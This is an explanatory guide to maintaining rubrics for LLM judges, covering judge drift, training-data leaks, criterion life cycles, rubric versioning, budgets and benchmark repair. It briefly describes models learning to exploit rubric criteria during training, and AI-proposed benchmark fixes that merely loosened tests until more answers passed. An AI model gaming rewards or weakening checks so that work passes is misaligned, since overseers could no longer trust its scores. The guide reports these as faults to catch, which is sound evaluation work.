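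To detect such changes, the developer can keep a fixed set of outputs, often called an anchor set, and have the judge rescore it regularly. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, one upgrade shifted essay scores by 13% of the scale, and 20 essays were enough to detect four of five shifts. A small set can work because the judge scores the same essays each time. If the change in score varies between essays with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of 10 ÷ √20 = 2.2 points. The set would then be large enough to detect a shift of 6 points but not one of 2.

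The anchor set also helps explain a change in a model's score. If the stored outputs get lower scores than before, the judge has changed. If only the new outputs score lower, the model has probably got worse. Editing the judge's instructions also counts as changing the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to separate these two explanations, and deliberately changes its judge by substituting a smaller model and by making the instructions stricter.

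Shan and Shao propose a measure of drift for individual criteria:

drift = 1 − correlation between the current scores and the original scores

Both sets of scores come from the same stored outputs. Shan and Shao intended the measure for use during training and say it still needs validation. Because the measure relies on correlation, it misses a uniform shift in scores. If three emails originally scored 90, 80 and 70 and now score 84, 74 and 64, the correlation is 1 and the drift is 0, although every score has fallen by 6 points. If every stored output meets a yes/no criterion, the correlation is undefined. The developer should therefore also report the average change in score and the share of verdicts that changed. Scoring the set twice with the original judge shows how much variation to expect when nothing has changed.

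The measure also can't detect outdated criteria. If the law on ending a lease changes, the judge will keep giving the old notes the same scores, so the measured drift will be zero.

It is best to score the anchor set with both the old and new judges before switching, because the old judge may become unavailable. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the provider of one judge restricted access to it partway through the study.

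### Leaks into training data

If a model has trained on a rubric, or on answers written to satisfy it, its score may rise without its general ability improving. A developer can check for this by keeping some similar prompts and their rubrics private. Suppose an older model scores 70 on the public prompts and 68 on the private ones, and a new model scores 82 and 71. The new model gained 12 points on the public prompts but only 3 on the private ones, so this kind of training could explain up to 9 of the 12 points. The gap doesn't prove that it did, because the developer may have improved the model on the particular topics that the public prompts cover.

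Rewording the criteria won't solve the problem if the model has already learned good answers to the prompts. The developer needs new prompts with new rubrics and should send the private ones only to services that don't train on customers' data.

### A life cycle for criteria

Developers who regularly add criteria also need rules for removing them. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) give a detailed set in *When the Critic Falls Behind*. Their system, RuHarness, improves an AI agent by changing its harness, the instructions, tools and memory around the underlying model. In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and a model looks for recurring causes of failure and turns them into criteria. A judge that doesn't know whether the agent succeeded then marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. The most useful criteria guide the next changes to the harness.

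New criteria first have to pass an admission check. RuHarness rejects a criterion if more than 80% of the judge's verdicts on it are "not applicable", if no failed attempt violates it, or if more than 90% of attempts violate it, including more than 90% of the successful ones. The survivors begin on probation and then follow these rules:

| Current state | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | Violations predict failure (P > 0) | Active |
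| Probation | No violations for four rounds | Retired |
| Active | Under 5% of attempts violate it for three rounds | Dormant |
| Active | The share of "not applicable" verdicts stays high for three rounds after rising | Dormant |
| Active | P stays below 0.10 for three rounds | Retired |
| Dormant | At least 15% of attempts violate it | Active |
| Dormant | It stays dormant for four rounds | Retired |

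P measures how much a violation raises the chance of failure:

P = failure rate among attempts that violate the criterion − failure rate among all attempts to which it applies

If 40 of 100 attempts fail, and 14 of the 20 that violate a criterion fail, P is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. RuHarness can use only active criteria to guide changes to the harness, but it keeps checking dormant ones in case the old problem returns. The gap between 5% and 15% stops a criterion from switching back and forth between active and dormant. The two thresholds for P are less compatible, because a criterion with a steady P of 0.05 becomes active and then retires three rounds later.

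On tasks that RuHarness hadn't used to make its changes, the agent averaged 53.7 with changing criteria, 45.8 with no criteria and 44.4 with a fixed set. Chen and colleagues suggest that outdated criteria direct attention to problems the agent has already solved. Changing the criteria has a large advantage, but there is only weak evidence that a fixed set is worse than none. Fixed criteria did better than none in three of the five types of task, and each test set contained only 36 to 100 tasks.

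These rules suit a system that someone is trying to improve, where the main question is what to fix next, but only some of them suit a measurement. Probation works for measurement because a developer can have the judge score a new criterion for a while without counting it, then include it in the next version if it works well. Retiring criteria unrelated to quality also makes sense, but P requires an independent record of success, such as whether a program passed its tests. For emails or legal notes, the developer could use an expert's overall verdict instead.

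The rule that retires rarely violated criteria would do harm. Suppose one email in 200 reveals another customer's address. Because the failure rate is only 0.5%, the rule would make an active criterion against this dormant after three rounds and retire it after four more. A company that sends 10,000 emails a month would still be exposing about 50 addresses each month. The admission check could also reject a criterion about medical emergencies just because most conversations don't involve one.

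A safety criterion should therefore stay in the rubric for as long as the failure would matter. It also needs a sample large enough to catch rare failures. With a failure rate of 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 emails will contain no failures (0.995¹⁰⁰), and it takes about 600 emails to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The developer should report the failure rate separately from the average score, because a few failures will hardly change the average.

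Other criteria that nearly every output meets can leave the main score when a new version comes out. As in training, the developer should keep checking them on a sample, because a newer model can behave worse than an older one in a particular respect. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, which scored emotional support conversations on scales from 1 to 10, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on knowing when not to give advice. Its average over all nine scales fell by only 0.32, so someone looking only at the average could easily have missed the problem. When instructed not to advise unless asked, GPT-5 scored above GPT-4.1's usual level, so it still had the ability but often didn't use it by default.

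### Versions and rescoring

Scores from different versions of a rubric aren't directly comparable. Suppose a company tests its old model with version 1 of a rubric and the model scores 70. The company then makes the rubric stricter and tests a new model with version 2. The new model scores 68, so it seems to be 2 points worse.

To find out whether the new model really is worse, the company scores the old model's stored outputs with version 2 of the rubric and the new model's outputs with version 1.

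| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change of version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70 | 64 | −6 |
| New model | 74 | 68 | −6 |
| Change of model | +4 | +4 | |

Version 2 lowers both models' scores by 6 points, and the new model is actually 4 points better. Scoring both models with version 2 would have been enough to show the 4-point gain. The new model's version 1 score also shows whether the rubric change affects both models equally. If the new model had scored 71 with version 1, its gain would have been 1 point under version 1 and 4 under version 2. The company would then have to decide which version better reflects what it wants.

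Rescoring is possible only if the developer has kept the outputs. The developer should also keep the prompts, the verdicts and a record of each change and the reason for it. If the judge assesses one criterion per call, it only has to rejudge the criteria that changed, and the developer can recalculate the total from the new and stored verdicts. If the judge reads the whole rubric at once, it has to score everything again, because one new criterion may affect its verdicts on the others.

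Some repairs require new outputs. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which models apply written rules to cases, explains that a corrected answer or scoring program can be applied to old responses if the rules, the question and the case stay the same. If the correction adds missing text or changes the question, the models have to answer again. In a benchmark on airline baggage fees, for example, asking for the cheapest way to allocate the bags would resolve an ambiguity but also create a new task. Similarly, if the developer adds the landlord's address to the office lease prompt, it would be unfair to mark down old notes for leaving the address out.

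Some revisions affect the results less than others. The same paper compares several versions of the rubric for emotional support conversations. The researchers first removed two of the original nine scales that overlapped with others, and the shorter version ranked the models almost as before, with a correlation of 0.96. They then had a model propose additions until there were 11 scales, and rescored the original GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 conversations. GPT-5's deficit in knowing when not to give advice was 2.53 points, compared with 2.44 before.

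Neither revision reworded the scales it kept, which partly explains this stability. Another version reworded the scales so that the judge had more to count and less to interpret. This reduced the disagreement between strong judges by 85% but made little difference to a small judge. Adding or removing criteria is therefore safer than rewording them for anyone who wants to track individual criteria over time. Rewording can improve a criterion, but the scores that follow need to be treated as a new series.

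Regenerating a rubric with the same model also creates a new version. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) generated three rubrics for each programming task. The rubrics were similar in length and gave almost the same total weight to each aspect of quality, but their individual criteria differed. Scores for the same code varied about four times as much between rubrics (a standard deviation of 0.081) as between repeated judgments with one rubric (0.020). A developer should store the generated rubric, not just the prompt that produced it.

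Before releasing a new version of the rubric, the developer should check that the judge responds to the edits. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and had the judge assess the same responses again. The verdict changed as it should have in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. The judges that Weng and colleagues tested responded much more to changes in a safety policy, so the problem seems to depend on the judge and the task. A simple test is to have the judge reassess a few stored outputs whose verdicts should change under the new wording.

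The new version should also agree better with experts than the old one. *SkillCoach* (2026), which automatically revises rubrics for AI agents, compares its first and revised rubrics against a human reference on the same 50 cases, taken from types of task it didn't use for the revision. A developer can do the same by having an expert judge about 50 stored outputs without seeing either version's scores. If the new version doesn't match the expert's judgments any better, it probably isn't worth losing the ability to compare new scores with earlier ones, unless the new version corrects a clear error.

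Developers can limit the number of breaks by collecting minor corrections and releasing them together, perhaps twice a year. But if a criterion rewards dangerous advice, the developer should remove it at once, issue a new version of the rubric and rescore the stored outputs of every model still in the comparison.

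## Setting a budget for the first year and after

A rubric budget should cover at least a year, because after the experts finish writing the criteria, someone still has to check the judge, run the evaluations and correct any criteria that turn out to be wrong.

Hardly any published study reports the cost of this upkeep separately. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work for AI agents, is typical. Its 20 rubrics, each shared by six related tasks, took about 1,200 person-hours, or 60 hours per rubric. But that total also covers collecting the cases, removing identifying details, writing reference answers and reviewing everything, so a developer can't use it to estimate the cost of a later revision. The clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* logged their hours carefully, but only for creating rubrics.

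The evidence on how much repair a benchmark needs is better. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands on a computer. People and models had reviewed the tasks before release, yet within months 28 of them (31%) needed repair. This figure doesn't show how much the repairs cost, and Terminal-Bench checks its tasks with code instead of rubrics, so the rate for rubrics may differ. In 12 of the 28 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a web page. Many of the other faults, such as tests that enforced a rule missing from the instructions, had been there from the start, so the first round of repairs will probably be the largest.

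### A worked budget

Suppose a developer needs 500 task-specific rubrics with 10 criteria each and pays experts $100 an hour.

| Item | Assumption | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 25 rubrics at 3 hours each, including discussion and rewriting | $7,500 | – |
| Writing | 500 rubrics at 1.5 hours each | $75,000 | – |
| Second review | 15 minutes per rubric | $12,500 | – |
| Judge validation | 20 hours to label about 300 verdicts | $2,000 | $2,000 |
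| Scoring | 100 runs at $27.50 each | $2,750 | $2,750 |
| Scheduled revision | 20% of rubrics each quarter, at half an hour each | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Unscheduled repair | 50 rubrics at an hour each | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Owner's time | 4 hours a week for 50 weeks | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total** | | **$144,750** | **$49,750** |

These figures are assumptions, not averages from real projects. The scoring line uses the earlier price for one judge call per criterion and leaves out the cost of generating the outputs. The time for second review is tight. At *OfficeTown*'s rate of about 12 recommended changes per 100 criteria, reviewers would propose about 600 changes, or just over one per rubric.

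Unscheduled repair has its own budget line because some faults can't wait for the next quarter and finding the cause of a fault takes longer than a routine check. The owner reads complaints, decides which ones need action and keeps the record of versions. This work probably won't get done unless the budget includes pay for a named person to do it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a template for documenting evaluations, including who owns the maintenance, how users can report problems and which events will trigger a re-evaluation.

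Revising a rubric also raises scoring costs slightly. In *CoReflect*, a rubric grew by 59% over three versions, from 1,376 to 2,191 tokens, but the total text a rater had to read, including the conversation, grew by less than 10%. Over the same versions, the average error against human scores fell from 0.70 to 0.51. If 100 rubrics change, rescoring the stored outputs of 20 models on those tasks costs only about $110.

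### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Low, base and high values | First-year total, low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' hourly rate | $50, $100, $200 | $73,750 to $286,750 |
| Hours to write a rubric | 0.75, 1.5, 3 | $107,250 to $219,750 |
| Share of rubrics revised each quarter | 5%, 20%, 40% | $129,750 to $164,750 |
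| Time per revision | 15, 30, 60 minutes | $134,750 to $164,750 |
| Cost of a scoring run | $10, $27.50, $82.50 | $143,000 to $150,250 |

The hourly rate affects the total cost most because it applies to every budget item except scoring, but a developer can learn it by asking for quotes. The time needed to write a rubric is harder to know in advance and is the largest remaining uncertainty in the first year's budget.

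The share revised each quarter affects the budget more in later years, because the cost of revision recurs. Scheduled revision costs $5,000 a year if the share is 5% and $40,000 if it is 40%. Over three years the difference is $105,000, almost as much as the $112,500 difference in cost between the low and high writing times. At 40%, the developer will have spent more on revision than on writing before the end of the second year.

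A pilot of 20 to 30 rubrics can estimate the writing time fairly well. If 25 rubrics take an average of 1.5 hours each, with a standard deviation of 0.75 hours, the standard error is 0.75 ÷ √25 = 0.15 hours. The 95% margin of error is then about 0.3 hours per rubric, or about $15,000 for all 500.

The same pilot gives only a rough estimate of the revision share. If 5 of the 25 rubrics need revision, the true share could be from about 9% to 39%, or $9,000 to $39,000 a year. A two-week pilot also can't show how many rubrics will go out of date in three months. The developer can find some faults early by having an expert recheck the pilot rubrics against outputs from a newer model. But the first scheduled revision will give a much better estimate, so it makes sense to commit money for that quarter and hold the rest in reserve until that revision is done.

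### More tasks, more criteria or more raters

A developer with a fixed budget can write rubrics for more tasks, write more criteria per task, or have more people or judge models score each output. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, helps with this choice. It splits the variance in scores by source, then predicts how much each kind of extra data would reduce the error.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the theory to benchmarks that use judge models. Nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models, each with three different set-ups) from 0 to 5 on prompts from several benchmarks. When an evaluator compares systems,

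error variance = A ÷ tasks + B ÷ judges + C ÷ (tasks × judges) + D ÷ (tasks × judges × runs)

A is large when systems have different strengths, for example when one does better at mathematics and another at writing. B is large when judges favour different systems. C covers preferences that a judge shows only on particular tasks, and D is the random variation when the same judge scores the same output again. On prompts from MT-Bench, A was 0.286 and C was 0.267. Working back from the reliability figures that Anand reports gives about 0.029 for B and 0.10 for D.

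The smallest difference between two systems that an evaluation can reliably detect is about 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). With a starting design of 30 tasks, one judge and one run, the formulas give these results.

| Design | Judge calls per system | Error variance | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, one judge | 30 | 0.051 | 0.63 points |
| The same, with each output scored twice | 60 | 0.049 | 0.62 points |
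| 60 tasks, one judge | 60 | 0.040 | 0.56 points |
| 30 tasks, two judges | 60 | 0.030 | 0.48 points |
| 30 tasks, shared out among three judges | 30 | 0.031 | 0.49 points |

Adding a second judge reduces the error far more than adding a second run or 30 more tasks. It is also far cheaper than adding tasks if each new task needs an expert's rubric. In the worked budget, writing and reviewing 30 rubrics costs $5,250, while a second judge for 30 outputs costs $1.65. Adding tasks does not reduce B ÷ judges, so with one judge the smallest detectable difference never falls below about 0.47 points. With six judges, however, more than half of the remaining variance comes from A, so any additional money should go to more tasks.

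The setup in the last row of the table needs no extra calls. Each judge scores a third of the tasks, and every system's output for a given task goes to the same judge. *CyclicJudge* (2026) studies a similar rotation as a way to allocate a fixed number of calls.

These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of extra judges. Anand's panel included an outdated judge and a deliberately weak one, which raised B. Disagreement was much smaller with six current judges. The theory also measures only whether a result would repeat, not whether it is right. On a set of news summaries, going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

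Improving the scoring instructions is worth doing before paying for more judges. When Anand replaced a general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, wider scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed for good reliability fell from 18 to 3. Choosing better tasks also helps. Using about 720 judge calls, Anand scored five systems on 71 candidate prompts and kept the 38 on which their scores differed most. A developer could do the same with a shared rubric before paying experts to write task-specific ones, though the chosen prompts may not distinguish next year's models.

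Adding criteria has a different trade-off, because it makes each rubric slower to write. Suppose that each task takes 40 minutes of reading and preparation, plus 5 minutes per criterion, so that a rubric with 10 criteria takes 1.5 hours. Let a be the variance of the true gap between two models from task to task, and b the variance between criteria within a task. The error variance is then (a + b ÷ criteria) ÷ tasks, and the best number of criteria is

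√((b ÷ a) × (preparation time ÷ time per criterion))

If a is 0.04 and b is 0.20, this gives √(5 × 8), or about six criteria per task. For $75,000, the developer could have 692 tasks with five criteria each, 500 with ten, or 321 with twenty. The standard errors would be 1.08, 1.10 and 1.25 points out of 100, so going from five criteria to ten barely reduces precision, but going to twenty reduces it noticeably. The formula treats criteria as interchangeable, but they aren't. A rubric for the office lease note still needs its criterion about the disputed rent, whatever number the formula gives.

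The best way to divide the money also depends on the decision. Anand's formula is for comparing systems, whereas a pass mark depends on the size of each score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines the error in the score itself. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between judges contributed 43.8% of the variance. Replacing some of the items with extra judges would cut the standard error by 9% at the same cost. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions would cut it by 49% for nine times the cost, but a design 120 times as expensive would add only another 5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, about 80% of the variance came from the questions, so the money was better spent on more questions. Messing also found that a small pilot led to the same broad recommendations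 as a study eight times as large, so a developer can run this analysis on the pilot's outputs before spending the rest of the budget.

With human raters, the same analysis can show that the planned number of raters is far too small. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three people rated how well eight models summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in emojis. Ranking the models reliably would have taken 27 raters, and with only three, no number of sentences would have been enough. Clear criteria should reduce such disagreement, but a developer who plans to rely on three people's overall impressions should first test whether three are enough. Reliability can also be low when raters agree, if the models' scores are too close together. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, one scale had a reliability of only 0.60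 because nearly every model scored close to the maximum, so it needed harder tasks rather than more raters.

### Repair or retire

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes repairing a benchmark when a fault affects only part of it, as when some prompts have leaked or one type of task is overrepresented. It recommends retiring a benchmark when the task no longer matters or the benchmark rests on an assumption that is no longer true. One example is a test in which a model must find a single fact in a long text, although many real uses require finding several facts and reasoning about them. Wrong answers or criteria can justify either repair or retirement, depending on how many there are. San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds.

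The budget allows 1.75 hours for a new rubric, including review, and half an hour for a revision. A rubric that needs revision every quarter therefore takes two hours a year, which is more than writing a new one. Repeated revisions can also mean that the prompt is at fault, in which case rewriting the criteria again won't help.

Developers should set the conditions for retiring a rubric before they see any scores, because it is tempting to keep a benchmark that their own model does well on. When they retire a rubric, they should archive it with its outputs, explain how to interpret the old scores and name a replacement if there is one.

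### A product team with one shared rubric

The furniture company needs only one rubric for its emails, so writing it is a small part of the budget. Three days of an expert's time would cost $2,400 and judge validation another $2,000. An owner who spends two hours a week on the rubric would cost $10,000 a year. The team should spend first on having the expert read real emails and label verdicts, since a mistake in a shared criterion affects every score. It should then add prompts, which cost only a few cents each for the email and the judge because they share the rubric.

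The team should revise the rubric here more in response to events than on a schedule. Such events include a change in company policy, a new judge, and a complaint about an email that scored well. After a revision, the team can rescore the few models it still cares about and doesn't need to preserve a long series of results.

The team should retire the rubric when it no longer makes the decision that the score was for, or when most of the criteria would need rewriting. If every candidate model gets nearly full marks, the rubric can't help the team choose between them. That may not be a defect, because models may really have mastered the task, as *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) points out. The team can then keep the criteria for serious faults as a check before each release and drop the rest.

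### A public benchmark that must stay comparable

For a public benchmark, the money should go first to second review and testing before release, because other people will publish scores affected by any faults that remain. The repair reserve comes next, and it should be larger than in the worked budget if the tasks depend on software, websites or regulations that change.

Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on Terminal-Bench before and after it was repaired. Individual scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and some agents moved by up to three places, but the overall order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. A repair may therefore leave most of a ranking intact while making old scores and narrow leads unreliable.

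Language models can reduce the work of looking for faults. Buchanan and colleagues had AI agents examine each task, past attempts at it and users' complaints, then propose repairs for a person to approve. The precision and recall they report imply that the agents flagged about 35 of the 89 tasks, including 20 of the 28 eventually repaired. A maintainer who checked only the flagged tasks would check about 60% fewer tasks but miss eight faulty ones. The true miss rate may be higher, because the agents helped to decide what counted as a fault. On another benchmark, people checked all 34 sampled tasks. They found that 12 of the 14 flagged tasks were faulty, but that the agents had missed other faults, including an incorrect reference answer.

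Maintainers should repair confirmed errors, normally in the next numbered version. They should reject repairs like some of those proposed for Terminal-Bench, which only loosened a test until more answers passed and didn't fix the instruction that had caused the problem. If a proper repair makes a task easier or harder, they should record the change instead of adjusting the task until its old pass rate returns.

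When the best models' scores differ by less than the margin of error, the benchmark needs harder tasks or a successor. Retiring the benchmark is better than repairing it if the task is no longer important, or if the repairs would change so many tasks that the new scores would be hard to compare with the old ones.

### A training run whose criteria wear out in days

A quarterly budget is of little use for a training run, since models can saturate or learn to exploit a criterion within days. The developer should spend first on an accurate judge and on an evaluation that isn't used in training. Short expert sessions during the run are a better use of money than long ones before it, because the expert can't foresee every trick the model will find. For a ten-day run, four hours of an expert's time every two days would cost $2,000. At the earlier prices, judging 20,000 rollouts with one call per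 criterion would cost another $1,100.

Automatic revision needs a spending limit. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang and colleagues revised rubrics for up to fifteen rounds. Accuracy rose in the early rounds and then largely levelled off, while the size of the rubrics, the tokens used and the time taken kept increasing. They revised the rubrics before any training, so the study doesn't show how many revisions a training run needs. A reasonable rule is to stop after two rounds without improvement on examples that weren't used to make the revisions.

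The developer should revise a training rubric when nearly all rollouts meet a criterion over many prompts, or when the reward rises while the independent evaluation gets worse. In the second case, the developer should pause the run before changing anything, since each further step may reinforce the fault. Comparability with earlier scores matters much less for a training rubric than for a benchmark.

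If the model finds a new way to exploit the rubric after every repair, the developer should drop the rubric during the run and try a different reward, such as pairwise comparison. Otherwise, the developer can keep using the rubric until the run ends. It would be a poor test of the finished model, which has learned to satisfy it, but the record of what went wrong is a good starting point for the next model's rubric.
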